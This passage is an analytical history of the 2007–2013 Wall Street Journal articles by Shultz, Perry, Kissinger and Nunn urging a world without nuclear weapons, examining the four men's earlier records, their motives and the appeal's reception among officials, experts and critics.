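*Toward a Nuclear-Free World*, the second article by the four, appeared on 15 January 2008 with support from Gorbachev and fourteen former senior American officials. Thirty-seven conference participants endorsed it, including a Russian general and a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Most of it listed steps that Washington and Moscow could start that year. The 1991 START treaty was due to expire in December 2009, and the four wanted its inspection rules extended. They wanted both countries to discard any remaining Cold War plans for massive attacks, allow more time for launch decisions,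 and eventually put physical barriers in the chain of command that would slow a launch. They had begun to worry that hackers might break into a nuclear state's command system. They also proposed that the two countries build missile defences and early-warning systems together, although the Reykjavik talks had broken down over missile defence.

Two of the 2007 demands had become weaker. The four now called for a dialogue on gathering short-range weapons into fewer places, and eventually eliminating them, rather than for immediate elimination. They also proposed a review of the test ban, looking first at how well monitors could detect a secret test and then at how well American warheads could do without testing. In an often-quoted image, they compared a world without nuclear weapons to the top of a very tall mountain, which nobody could see from where they stood, and called for climbing to higher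 ground from which it would be more visible.

The mountain image is honest, because it shows that the four did not know the route, but it is also convenient, because it makes their ignorance of it a reason to set off rather than stay put. Someone who doubts that there is a route can reply that disarmament may stall partway, with so few weapons left that cheating is worthwhile and no means of catching the cheat, and that this would be more dangerous than never starting. The four thought that not starting was riskier.

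On 20 January 2010 they published an article called "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent", which they later reprinted in a booklet, *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*. It restated the goal of abolition, then turned to maintaining the arsenal. They wanted American weapons to be safe from accidental detonation, secure against unauthorised use, and reliable enough to deter for as long as other countries had nuclear weapons. The three weapons laboratories had managed this for fifteen years without nuclear tests, but Congress and the White House had cut the laboratories' science budgets deeply over the previous five years, and the four wanted the money restored.

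They relied on two reports. A commission led by Perry and another former defense secretary, James Schlesinger, had called for large investments in the weapons plants and more money for the laboratories. JASON, an independent group of scientists with access to the classified data, had found that existing methods could keep the warheads in service for decades, but that the expertise behind those methods was at risk. The four also gave their own reasons why someone who wanted abolition should support this spending. As the number of warheads falls, the government needs more confidence in each one that remains, and the scientists who maintain warheads would also work out how to verify that other countries had dismantled theirs.

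The request still annoyed some of their allies. By then the four were commonly called the "four horsemen", and in *The Four Horsemen Return* (2010) the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, objected that the four called the investments urgent without explaining why existing facilities fell short. The complaint is fair about the production plants but less fair about the scientists, since JASON had blamed unstable programmes and worsening working conditions for the threat to their expertise. The center suspected that the four, like the Obama administration, backed the spending to win Senate votes for a new treaty with Russia.

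The 2010 article did not contradict the 2007 one, because the four had never proposed letting the arsenal decay while other countries kept theirs. But it did state an order of priority that they had not stated before. "Providing for this nation's defense," they wrote, "will always take precedence over all other priorities."

### Deterrence without relying mainly on the bomb

In "Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Proliferation", published on 7 March 2011, the four tried to say what might replace mutual assured destruction. They argued that mutual assured destruction had prevented only the very worst outcomes. Thousands of warheads on each side had not stopped the Soviet Union from sending troops into Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 or Afghanistan in 1979, prevented the wars in Korea and Vietnam, or saved the Soviet Union from collapse. A defender of deterrence could answer that none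 of these was a Soviet attack on a NATO member, which American weapons mainly existed to prevent.

The four wanted nations to move by stages to a deterrence that did "not rely primarily on nuclear weapons or nuclear threats". They now said outright that relying on nuclear weapons was encouraging, or at least excusing, their spread. They also admitted that some governments would keep wanting the bomb, because they had a nuclear-armed neighbour or a weaker army, until someone dealt with the underlying conflict. While nuclear weapons existed, they wanted the United States to keep a reliable stockpile, mainly to deter nuclear attack and reassure allies. They said American and Russian cuts would reach an "inherent limit" if other nuclear states built up their forces.

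The four said little in their 2011 article about what would replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. They called non-nuclear means of deterrence a vital issue, but left the United States and its allies to work out changes together over time. Reagan's offers at Reykjavik had raised the same difficulty for Western Europe.

Their fifth joint article, *Next Steps in Reducing Nuclear Risks*, came out on 6 March 2013. By then they could point to the New START treaty of 2010 and two summits on nuclear security. They asked governments to secure bomb materials, which were still stored at hundreds of sites in 28 countries, and to agree to take a percentage of American and Russian warheads off prompt launch. They also wanted American laboratories to work on verification with scientists from around the world. To pursue these steps, they proposed a "coalition of willing states" whose heads of government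 would meet on a timetable.

They said Washington should carefully examine going below the New START limits, but that any cuts would have to be strictly reciprocal, verifiable, and accompanied by stable funding for the arsenal. They had recommended the laboratory money in 2010, and now made it a precondition for further cuts.

*The Four Horsemen Ride Again* (2013), an article in the foreign policy magazine The National Interest, pointed out that the proposals carefully avoided the Senate. The four spoke of "coordinated mutual actions" with Russia rather than a new treaty. Avoiding the Senate made sense after the hard fight over New START, but the four also dropped the test ban, the fourth of their eight steps, without explaining why.

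After Shultz died in February 2021, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn paid tribute to him in *Perry, Kissinger, Nunn in the WSJ* as the leader of their campaign. They restated the mission in the same words as before and repeated almost exactly the 2007 argument that the vision and the actions depend on each other. They also returned to Reagan's description of nuclear weapons as "totally irrational, totally inhumane".

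### What the articles left open

The four kept the goal in every article, but the phrase they used most often, ending nuclear weapons "as a threat to the world", is looser than abolition and as ambiguous as Reagan's speeches. They committed themselves more plainly in 2007, when they endorsed setting the goal of "a world free of nuclear weapons", and in 2011, when they wrote of weapons being "ultimately eliminated". They also committed themselves to near-term steps, most of which the American government could begin alone or with Russia.

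The four wanted to revive the vision of Reykjavik, but they left out its ten-year timetable and never gave a date for abolition, so nobody could use their articles to show that the United States had fallen behind. They supported treaties on testing, nuclear material, and Russian and American forces, but they did not propose a treaty to abolish the weapons themselves. They also did not ask the United States to cut its arsenal alone. In 2007 they wrote of cuts by all nuclear states, and in 2013 they insisted on reciprocity.

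The four did not call for a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a common demand among people who want to reduce reliance on them. They also did not say how few warheads would be enough on the way to abolition, or who would inspect a disarmed world and punish a country that broke the rules.

A campaigner could reasonably call this a wish with a list of arms control measures attached. Most of the measures were already familiar to specialists, and an administration could adopt them without committing to abolition. But the vagueness made the appeal easier for a former defense secretary to sign, since it didn't commit him to any particular cut he might think reckless. An appeal for a deadline or a unilateral reduction would have been bolder, but fewer people would probably have signed it.

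### The Nuclear Security Project

Nunn, one of the four, co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) with Ted Turner, the founder of CNN. The charity had worked since 2001 to reduce the dangers of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It announced in *NTI Board of Directors Endorses Vision and Steps* that its board had unanimously made the vision and steps of the 2007 article a major focus of its work. Turner added that NTI had been advocating the steps for some time.

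NTI was already paying for work on one of them. In autumn 2006 it had offered $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, towards a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that agreed not to enrich their own uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency would own the reserve, and NTI would pay only after other governments had contributed $100 million. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Annual Report 2008* (2008) lists pledges of $50 million from the United States, $32 million from the European Union, $10 million each from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and $5 million from Norway.

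The article also led to the Nuclear Security Project. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Annual Report 2007* (2007), the four guided the project, and NTI ran it in cooperation with the Hoover Institution. It aimed to get governments to rethink their nuclear policies, both by approaching them directly and by reaching the security experts, academics, business leaders and journalists who influence them. As part of this work, the four met Barack Obama in the Oval Office in May 2009 and attended a UN Security Council summit on nuclear weapons that September. In 2011, three of them spoke to parliamentarians in London.

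Foundations paid for part of the work. The Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation, says in *Five Cold Warriors and Their Quest to Ban the Bomb* (2015) that it gave money both to NTI, the organisation behind the campaign, and to Philip Taubman's *The Partnership*, the best-known history of the campaign. Taubman's book counts Drell as the fifth cold warrior.

The article also helped to bring in money for other groups. The Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian funder, started a nuclear programme in 2008. ORS Impact's evaluation, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), lists the 2007 article among the developments that drew the foundation back into the field, along with Obama's election and growing interest in nuclear power in countries such as Brazil and Turkey. Over seven years the foundation made 128 grants worth $24.7 million, with more than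 half of the money going to five organisations.

The project also made a documentary, *Nuclear Tipping Point*, named after a phrase in the 2008 article. The actor Michael Douglas narrated it, and Colin Powell, the former secretary of state and retired general, introduced it. It includes interviews with the four and Gorbachev. The film premiered at Universal Studios in Los Angeles in 2010, and the White House screened it shortly before that year's Nuclear Security Summit. NTI gave it away in 35- and 55-minute versions with subtitles in six languages, and a Stanford education programme wrote an accompanying guide for high school teachers.

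## Were the four really hawks, and did they really change their minds?

People usually tell the story of the four as a conversion. The Los Angeles Times review of Taubman's book describes Cold War hawks becoming "relative doves", and a writer in The Nation called the four "archbishops of the cold war nuclear priesthood". That story is true only if they started as hawks and later changed their minds about abolition, and both conditions fit some of them much better than others.

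### Four records before 2007

Kissinger had the most hawkish record of the four on nuclear weapons. His 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* argued that the United States should be ready to fight a limited nuclear war, using only some of its weapons. *Band of Brothers Against the Bomb*, David Hoffman's review of Taubman's book for the Arms Control Association, quotes Kissinger calling this "our most effective strategy" against nuclear powers, or against a major power that could make up for poor technology with manpower. In government he approved missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets. These made the balance less stable, because one missile could now destroy several others in their silos. He and Nixon also used nuclear exercises in 1969 to unnerve the Kremlin over Vietnam, and again in 1973 to keep Moscow out of a war in the Middle East.

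But Kissinger was also the chief architect of détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union through talks, trade and agreements such as SALT I. Reagan attacked that policy when he ran against Ford for the Republican nomination in 1976. By 1987 their positions had reversed, and Kissinger joined Nixon in publicly criticising the terms Reagan was negotiating for the INF Treaty.

Shultz is the hardest to describe as a convert, because he had urged Reagan and Gorbachev to agree on abolition at Reykjavik. He also backed Reagan on missile defence there. James Carroll, citing Shultz's memoir in a column republished by Common Dreams (2007), writes that Reagan slipped Shultz a note asking "Am I wrong?" and Shultz whispered back that Reagan was right. In Reagan's government, Shultz generally favoured negotiation, in opposition to officials such as Richard Perle.

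Nunn supported deterrence and thought little of Reykjavik. Carroll quotes him saying that the near-agreement on abolition would have been an "embarrassing example of American ineptitude". But he did not always side with the Pentagon. A profile in the Washington Monthly (1982) said that hard work and an open mind had saved him from becoming "another John Tower", the hawkish Texan who then chaired the Armed Services Committee. Nunn had caught the Army overstating how well the volunteer force was doing. The failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran shook him because so many senior officers had approved such a poor plan.

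Nunn was already worried during the Cold War about how a nuclear war might start. He told Arms Control Today in January 2008 that he had expected NATO's commanders to ask for permission to use nuclear weapons at the beginning of any conventional war. He spent much of his time in the Senate trying to strengthen NATO's conventional forces, so that leaders would have days or even weeks to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He also worked to set up joint warning centres with the Soviet Union. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, he and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, wrote the law under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Hoffman recalls that other senators balked at first and that Nunn persisted.

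Perry did more than the other three to build the arsenal. He was Carter's under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and in his memoir, *My Journey at the Nuclear Brink*, he recounts how he rescued the faltering Trident submarine-missile programme and put cruise missiles on ageing B-52s so that the bombers could fire from beyond the reach of Soviet air defences. He also helped start the B-2 stealth bomber programme. But neither he nor his successors found a way to base the MX, a land-based missile with ten warheads, where a Soviet first strike could not destroy it.

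Perry, a mathematician who had founded a company to analyse Soviet missile tests, supported these programmes for technical reasons. He thought old American weapons were becoming vulnerable, which weakened deterrence. He also pushed precision weapons and stealth aircraft to offset the larger Soviet army without relying on more nuclear weapons. In the 1980s he became a prominent critic of SDI, which he thought unworkable, and as Clinton's defense secretary he fought for START II and the test ban. He had excellent security credentials, but little in this record shows a hard line towards adversaries.

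### Perry and the false alarm

Perry often explains his views with the story of the false alarm that he told at the 2007 conference. In his memoir he dates it to 9 November 1979, when the watch officer at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that looks out for missile attacks, rang him in the middle of the night. Someone had loaded a training tape into NORAD's computer in place of the operating tape, and the simulation looked real because it was designed to.

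The details change from one telling to another. In Perry's later book, according to Rai's (2021) review, *William J Perry and Tom Z Collina, The Button*, the call comes on 3 June 1980 and the number of missiles is 2,200 rather than 200. Declassified records collected by the National Security Archive show that the warning system failed on both occasions. In November 1979 it showed 1,400 missiles, and in 1980, after three more incidents in May and June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious". Perry told an interviewer that he was personally involved in two false alarms (WHRO, 2018), so he has probably combined the two.

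The general who rang Perry also knew by then that no attack was coming. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Secretary William Perry Talks at Google*, the general wanted help finding out what had gone wrong with his computer. The danger, as Perry has consistently said, was that somebody less careful might have been on duty.

The alarm did not make Perry an abolitionist at the time. In 1994, fifteen years later, he oversaw a review of nuclear policy that kept thousands of extra warheads in reserve as a "hedge" in case Russia turned hostile again. According to Hoffman, about 2,800 were still in reserve when Hoffman reviewed Taubman's book, on top of the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy. The alarm gave Perry a lasting fear of accidents, but he used it as an argument for abolition only after he had come to support abolition for other reasons.

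### When their reasons took hold

The four cited the end of the Soviet rivalry, new nuclear states and the risk of nuclear terrorism. These changes came at different times, which makes it easier to judge how much each one influenced the four.

If the breakup of the Soviet Union in December 1991 made mutual deterrence obsolete, as the four wrote in 2007, it did so well before Perry's review. David Cortright, a peace researcher at the University of Notre Dame, writes that Perry realised at the end of the Cold War that the remaining arsenals were a liability. Perry acted on part of that belief by funding the dismantling of missiles in Ukraine and elsewhere, but in 1994 he justified the hedge by a "small but real danger" that reform in Russia would fail. Carroll complained in 2007 that the threats had never come. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes Perry's caution look wiser than it did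 then, and it makes Shultz and colleagues' 2008 claim that Russia and the United States no longer saw each other as enemies look less sound.

Nunn thought the early 1990s had been a good time to make nuclear weapons matter less, and he regretted that the chance was missed. He blamed this partly on the decision to expand NATO, which left Russia outside Europe's main alliance. With a weaker army than NATO's, Russia came to rely on battlefield nuclear weapons, as NATO had done when the Soviet army was larger.

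Nunn had also worried about stolen weapons since 1991. At Harvard in October 2008, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), he said that "a terrorist without a return address" concerned him much more than a deliberate war between nuclear powers. Proliferation in North Korea and Iran was the newest danger. These dangers explain why the appeal was urgent better than they explain why it called for abolition.

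Nunn came closest to explaining the goal in the 2008 interview. He said his view had evolved over several years, and that his charity's work on a reserve of reactor fuel had convinced him. When he asked other governments to support the reserve, he found "no interest even among our best friends" in a system where some countries could enrich uranium and others could not. He concluded that the United States would not get the cooperation it needed without restoring the promise of disarmament in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

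This is some evidence for the weakest step in the 2007 article, the claim that disarming would help to stop the spread of weapons. It is one man's account of his own conversations, but he had a practical reason to pay attention to the answers, because his charity was trying to get the reserve built. However, the resentment he describes was about the right to enrich uranium, and it might have remained even after deep cuts in American warheads.

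### Retirement, Reagan and friends

Carroll attributed the appeal to what the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called "retirement syndrome", in which powerful people criticise their own policies once they are no longer responsible for them. He listed many earlier cases. Eisenhower warned about the military-industrial complex as he left office. McNamara spent decades attacking the strategic doctrines he had once set out. General George Lee Butler, who had commanded the American bomber and missile forces, called nuclear weapons "a fool's game" after he retired. Paul Nitze wrote in 1999 that he saw no compelling reason why the United States should not unilaterally give up its nuclear weapons, which went further than the four ever did.

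Retirement explains why the four could speak freely, since none of them had an administration to defend or allies to reassure. It explains the timing less well, because by January 2007 Nunn and Perry had been out of office for ten years, Shultz for eighteen and Kissinger for thirty. Old age fits the timing somewhat better. Shultz was 86, Kissinger 83 and Perry 79, though Nunn was only 68.

Guilt, or concern for how history would judge them, may also have played a part. Taubman writes that none of the men would call the campaign repentance but that it had an "undeniable patina of atonement". He thinks Perry comes closest to that. Perry tells his Stanford students that he helped create these weapons and so has a special responsibility to dismantle them. That sense of responsibility might make him more willing to accept his argument about accidents, but it does not make the argument weaker.

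Shultz's obvious personal motive was loyalty to Reagan. Cortright describes his aim as completing the unfinished business of Reykjavik. But Shultz had gone twenty years without publicly endorsing abolition again. According to Taubman, he kept his distance from Kampelman's proposal even in the months before the conference, then suddenly declared his support after hearing Kampelman speak. Hoffman, who was in the room, remembers thinking the speech a bit irrelevant and "woefully idealistic". Loyalty certainly shaped the article, which presents abolition as Reagan's idea, and it probably made Shultz easy to persuade, but somebody still had to raise the idea with him.

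Kirkus Reviews puts Drell at the centre of the group. He, Shultz and Perry all worked at Stanford, where he and Shultz had organised the conference. Yet he was only listed as a supporter of the article. Whatever the reason, this helped the appeal, because readers would have expected it from an arms control specialist. Drell's influence reached them through three former cabinet members and a senator instead.

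The influence of friends best explains why Kissinger joined. He told Taubman that he did so out of respect for the others and "might not have gone all that distance" alone. A friend of his told Taubman that Kissinger did not really believe in the goal and would love to find a way out. The Los Angeles Times review reports that, at the time of the first article, he told friends he doubted it could work. The review suggests that this let him claim credit if it succeeded or foresight if it failed. BASIC's *The Partnership*, a review for a British-American disarmament think tank, adds that he often questioned whether eliminating nuclear weapons was even desirable. Taubman sympathised with the campaign, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate doubts inside the group.

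### What each of them argued afterwards

Kissinger published his doubts in the Washington Post on 23 April 2012, in an article written with Brent Scowcroft, a retired general who had been national security adviser to Ford and George H. W. Bush. They had read that the Obama administration might seek a ceiling as low as 300 warheads. *Strategic Stability in Today's Nuclear World* argued that negotiators should aim for stability and choose warhead numbers that achieve it. If each side has very few weapons, an attacker might hope to destroy nearly all of the other's in a surprise strike, or to survive retaliation with the few that remained. Other countries' arsenals also start to matter more, and allies under American protection may decide to build their own bombs.

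They noted that Kissinger had supported working towards elimination, provided every stage was stable, transparent and verifiable. That is consistent with the joint articles, which never named a number of warheads. But their first requirement was a force large enough that, even after a first strike, it could retaliate more heavily than the aggressor would accept. McNamara had defined assured destruction in nearly the same way in 1967, and in 2008 the four had called that policy obsolete.

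Daryl Kimball replied for the Arms Control Association, in *Kissinger, Scowcroft Oped on Obama Nuclear Policy Review Overlooks Key Facts*, that the figure of 300 came from an unnamed source in a press report and was wrong. His reply answers the complaint about Obama but not the argument about low numbers. Kissinger did not break with the other three. He signed their article a year later, in 2013, and the tribute to Shultz in 2021.

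Nunn continued to support abolition but put most of his effort into the steps towards it. In 2008 he called it "insane" that a Russian president might have four or five minutes to decide whether a warning was real. He had suggested to both Vladimir Putin and George W. Bush that they order their generals to work out how to double the warning time, whatever it was. If no country could launch within a week, he said, the number of warheads would matter much less. After Obama endorsed abolition in Prague in April 2009, Nunn told The New Republic (*Sam Nunn On Obama's No-nukes Speech*) that deeds were even more important than words. He added that nobody would have the confidence to give up the last weapons until the world had a system that penalised countries for breaking their commitments. His concern with decision time was much the same as it had been in the Senate, but he had added abolition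 as a distant goal.

Perry moved the furthest of the four. He urged the Pentagon not to replace its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which sit in fixed silos on land (Shalal, 2015, *Former U.S. official urges Pentagon to skip buying new ICBMs*, Reuters). He said they posed the greatest threat of accidental nuclear war because they were easy to launch, and argued that submarines and a new bomber would be enough to deter an attack.

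Perry had once tried to find a safe way to base the MX missile, and he now wanted to do without land-based missiles altogether. According to CISAC's *Why It's Safe to Scrap America's ICBMs*, he wrote in the New York Times that the country could save tens of billions of dollars and still have "a robust nuclear arsenal", so he was not asking the United States to disarm first. Some people who agreed with him about Cold War habits still thought this went too far. *Dumping America's ICBMs Would Be a Big Mistake*, in The National Interest, argued that the country should gradually shrink its force of 450 land-based missiles but not scrap it yet.

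The record only partly supports the claim that the four were hawks who changed their minds. Nunn and Perry did come to support a goal they had not pursued in office, and they worked for it for years. But both had long worried about accidents and stolen weapons, and neither had been especially hawkish. Shultz returned to a position he had taken in 1986. Kissinger comes closest to being a real hawk, and he was the least convinced of the four about abolition. All four had a record of running American security policy and defending deterrence. So if their appeal carried more weight than a campaigner's, their security credentials alone could explain it, which makes their case a poor test of whether being a hawk adds anything.

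## How did officials, experts and the press receive the appeal?

Disarmament campaigners had argued for the same steps for years, and they saw at once that the appeal was news because of who had signed it. Two days after the article appeared, David Krieger, who ran the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a Californian campaign group, wrote in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world* (Krieger, 2007) that its signatories amazed him more than its proposals. He found nothing new in the arguments, which McNamara and General Butler had also made, but he did think it new that former officials of both parties were making them together.

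Robert Grey, a former ambassador who directed the Global Security Institute's Bipartisan Security Group, told the institute's supporters that the article reinforced a recent appeal by people known for a moral view of world affairs. He meant the Rome Declaration, which a group of Nobel Peace laureates had issued seven weeks before the article. Like the four, the laureates wanted a test ban in force, nuclear weapons off hair-trigger alert and stricter inspections. They went further, demanding immediate negotiations on abolition and promises never to use nuclear weapons first.

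The laureates were famous and wrote amid the same news about North Korea and Iran, but specialists went on to cite the four. In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, Thomas Schelling (2009) reported that hardly any of the analyses he had come across openly questioned the goal of total disarmament, and that nearly all invoked the Wall Street Journal articles. This consensus worried Schelling, who had himself won a Nobel prize, in economics, and had helped to create the theory of deterrence.

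### Who endorsed it

Gorbachev was among the first to back the appeal. He wrote in January 2007 that he felt a duty to support it because he had signed the first treaties to make real cuts in nuclear weapons. In June the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said that governments needed both a vision of a world free of nuclear weapons and progressive steps to cut warhead numbers, restating the central argument of the four. Her endorsement required little of Britain, where Parliament had voted three months earlier to start replacing the submarines that carry the country's warheads.

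In their 2008 article Shultz and colleagues quoted both of them and named fourteen former American officials who had indicated "general support for this project". Madeleine Albright, James Baker, Warren Christopher, Lawrence Eagleburger and Colin Powell had been secretary of state. Frank Carlucci, William Cohen, Melvin Laird and Robert McNamara had been secretary of defense. Richard Allen, Samuel Berger, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Anthony Lake and Robert McFarlane had been national security advisers. Seven had held these posts under Republican presidents and seven under Democrats.

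*The Eliminators*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, said that a large majority of former national security cabinet officials wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons. Their "general support" does not justify that claim. In 1984 McFarlane had told Reagan that talk of abolition was useful for embarrassing the left. Carlucci, who became national security adviser after Iran-Contra, had no interest in pursuing abolition. Both may have changed their minds over the next twenty years, but the 2008 article quotes neither of them, and a former official could give general support to the project because he liked the steps it proposed.

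The officials then in charge of the weapons, Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman, took a different view. In September 2008 they declared that the United States would need a nuclear force "for the foreseeable future", partly to protect its allies. That year's main presidential candidates were friendlier. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan writes in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009) that Barack Obama and John McCain both explicitly supported the vision of a world free of nuclear weapons during the campaign.

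Groups of senior figures abroad published their own versions. Sagan lists articles from five countries:

| Country | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 30 June 2008 | Former foreign secretaries Douglas Hurd, Malcolm Rifkind and David Owen, and George Robertson, a former NATO secretary general |
| Italy | 24 July 2008 | Former prime minister Massimo D'Alema, the politicians Gianfranco Fini, Giorgio La Malfa and Arturo Parisi, and the physicist Francesco Calogero |
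| Germany | 9 January 2009 | Former chancellor Helmut Schmidt, former president Richard von Weizsäcker, and former ministers Egon Bahr and Hans-Dietrich Genscher |
| Poland | 7 April 2009 | Former presidents Aleksander Kwaśniewski and Lech Wałęsa, and former prime minister Tadeusz Mazowiecki |
| Australia | 8 April 2009 | Former prime minister Malcolm Fraser, retired generals Peter Gration and John Sanderson, former minister Barry Jones, and the medical scientists Gustav Nossal and Tilman Ruff |

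Some of these people had strong security credentials too. Schmidt was chancellor when NATO decided to bring American medium-range missiles to Europe. But all five countries were American allies, and only Britain had warheads of its own to give up. Sagan's list includes nobody from France, Israel or the nuclear powers of Asia. The Polish and Australian articles came out within three days of Obama's speech in Prague endorsing abolition, so he may have influenced them as much as the four did.

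The subject became respectable among specialists. Schelling thought this was the first serious discussion of abolishing nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and noticed that it was taking place in professional journals. In August 2008 the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London published *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a study by George Perkovich and James Acton, and a conference on it produced seventeen response papers from around the world. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences gave the four and Drell a prize.

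### Why this appeal and not the earlier ones

The Rome laureates' experience suggests that an appeal needed people with security credentials to impress the specialists, but Paul Nitze's suggests that credentials were not enough. Scoblic (2008), in *Disarmament Redux*, writes that disarmament had long been taboo in the foreign policy establishment and that earlier appeals by elder statesmen had largely been ignored. His example is the article that Nitze published in 1999, at the age of 92. Nitze had been a leading opponent of SALT II, which made him a more convincing hawk than Nunn, Perry or Shultz. General Butler had spoken out as well.

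The mixture of parties may help explain the appeal's reception. Scoblic says that Democrats and Republicans alike respected the four. A conservative commentator, in the Washington Examiner's *The Big Four Support Nuclear Security*, thought that having two Democrats and two Republicans only enhanced their credibility, although he considered the goal wholly unrealistic. The Nuclear Security Project (2021) also advertised the four as a "nonpartisan alliance". A politician of either party could endorse the article by pointing to someone on his own side, which may be why both McCain and Obama could safely do so. Nitze had worked for presidents of both parties, but he signed his article alone.

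The money and staff behind the four better explain why interest lasted than why the appeal first drew attention. Their own booklet says they set up the Nuclear Security Project to use the attention their articles had already won. The claim is self-serving, but the dates support it, because Krieger wrote within two days and Gorbachev within the month. Some earlier organising did help: the Hoover conference had lined up Drell and sixteen other supporters. After the initial attention, the Nuclear Threat Initiative sponsored many of the meetings that Schelling describes, and more articles followed. Nitze, by contrast, wrote his article in his nineties, and it was his last.

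Timing is the hardest factor to judge. Democrats had just won control of Congress, which the Global Security Institute called a unique opportunity, and a presidential election with no incumbent was less than two years away. In *Struggling with The Bomb*, Christopher Ford (2025), the former official who read Article VI so narrowly, attributes the elder statesmen's enthusiasm to a benign period when American leaders no longer considered Russia an adversary and hoped for the best from China. He thinks that optimism has since faded for good reason.

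Ford's explanation fits 2007, but it fits the 1990s at least as well. Russian president Boris Yeltsin called the West an ally in 1992, yet Nitze's 1999 appeal went nowhere. By 2007 terrorists had attacked New York and Washington, and North Korea had tested a nuclear bomb. For a few years, people in Washington feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than they had in the 1990s and did not yet fear Moscow again, so a proposal to disarm alongside Russia to stop that spread made more sense than it had before or has since.

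The most likely explanation is that the four needed both their credentials and their bipartisan membership to be taken seriously, that the timing gave people a reason to care, and that the organisation kept the subject under discussion. This is a judgement, because the 2007 appeal differed from Nitze's in its bipartisan membership, organisation and timing, and the effect of each can't be tested separately.

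### Would the goal help to stop the spread of weapons?

Harold Brown, who had been Perry's superior as Carter's secretary of defense, and John Deutch, director of central intelligence under Clinton, answered the four in the same newspaper on 19 November 2007. In *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy*, Brown and Deutch (2007) accepted much of the programme. They wanted fewer American weapons and no new roles for them, better security for bomb materials, new controls on uranium enrichment, and negotiations to change the circumstances that make governments want a bomb.

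The four had argued that nobody would see the steps as fair or urgent without the goal of abolition. Brown and Deutch supported several of the steps as urgent, but they thought the goal would do harm even as a distant aspiration, because it would distort nearer decisions. They believed, for example, that Congress might accept a five-year test ban that could be renewed, but that people committed to abolition were unlikely to settle for one.

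They also attacked the claim that disarming would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A government wants a bomb, they wrote, because it thinks the bomb will make it safer, and nothing the United States does to its own arsenal will directly change that. In *The Illogic of Zero* (2010), the French analyst Bruno Tertrais pointed out that since the late 1980s the nuclear powers had cut their arsenals massively and the original five had stopped testing. He saw no effect on the programmes of India, Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan.

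The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal* found an inconsistency here. Defenders of the arsenal often say that American protection stops Japan and South Korea from building their own bombs, which would mean that American nuclear policy does affect what other governments decide. This is a good debating point, but that effect is a reason to keep the weapons. The federation's other example is more useful to the four. China would have more authority to tell North Korea to give up its bombs if it had given up its own. But this benefit would come only after the great powers had disarmed, and the four were promising benefits along the way.

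Sagan replied that the countries that mattered were the many that had kept their promise not to build a bomb, and might stop keeping it if the nuclear powers ignored theirs, rather than those on Tertrais's list. On that view, the alternative to moving towards abolition is a world with many more nuclear states. Tertrais doubted that partial cuts would satisfy such governments, since twenty-five years of reductions had mostly brought scepticism and further demands. The supporters' best evidence was still conversations like those Nunn had while trying to set up his fuel reserve. The critics' historical evidence is stronger on determined proliferators and much weaker on other countries.

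The conservative analysts Henry Sokolski and Gary Schmitt thought that some of the steps would backfire. In the Washington Examiner's *Advice for the Nuclear Abolitionists*, they wrote that a treaty to end production of bomb material would still let countries make the same material for civilian use, and so would strengthen Iran's claim to a right to enrich uranium. They also doubted that guaranteed fuel would stop governments from working on weapons. South Korea, Sweden, Taiwan, Israel and Iraq had all done weapons-related work alongside their civilian research, though none had declared plants for making nuclear fuel. That is a serious objection to the sixth of the eight steps, but it doesn't show that a country with its own enrichment plant would have been any safer.

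### Could anyone do without deterrence?

James Schlesinger, secretary of defense under Nixon and Ford, told the Wall Street Journal in 2009 that the United States used its nuclear weapons every day to deter enemies and reassure allies. According to RealClearWorld's *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2009), which carries part of the interview, he thought the country would need a strong deterrent "more or less in perpetuity". He compared abolition to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the 1920s treaty in which governments renounced war. Brown and Deutch had used the same comparison.

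Nunn replied on television that he agreed about the need for a strong deterrent and for protecting allies, according to an editor's note on a repost of *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World* (Kirkpatrick, 2009), the article that came out of the interview. But if the United States meant to keep its weapons forever, he said, "you can toss the Non-Proliferation Treaty right out of the window". Each man was pointing to a way the other's policy might spread the bomb. Schlesinger warned that allies might build their own weapons if they stopped trusting American protection, and Nunn that non-nuclear states might do so if they stopped believing in the treaty.

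Sagan proposed that the United States keep its defence commitments to allies but threaten nuclear retaliation only for a nuclear attack, and answer chemical, biological or conventional attacks with other forces. He thought some allies would welcome this, but admitted that others would resist and that NATO still described nuclear weapons as essential in its official doctrine.

Schelling could find no one who had worked out what would happen if a major war broke out after abolition. Governments would still know how to make a bomb, he wrote, and enough plutonium for one could be hidden in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. A responsible government would therefore keep some in reserve and assume that others had done the same. At the start of a war, or even when one seemed likely, they would all race to rebuild. The winner might bomb its rivals' laboratories and demand surrender, and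 each government would plan to strike first. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." He added that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that the war that began that year produced them.

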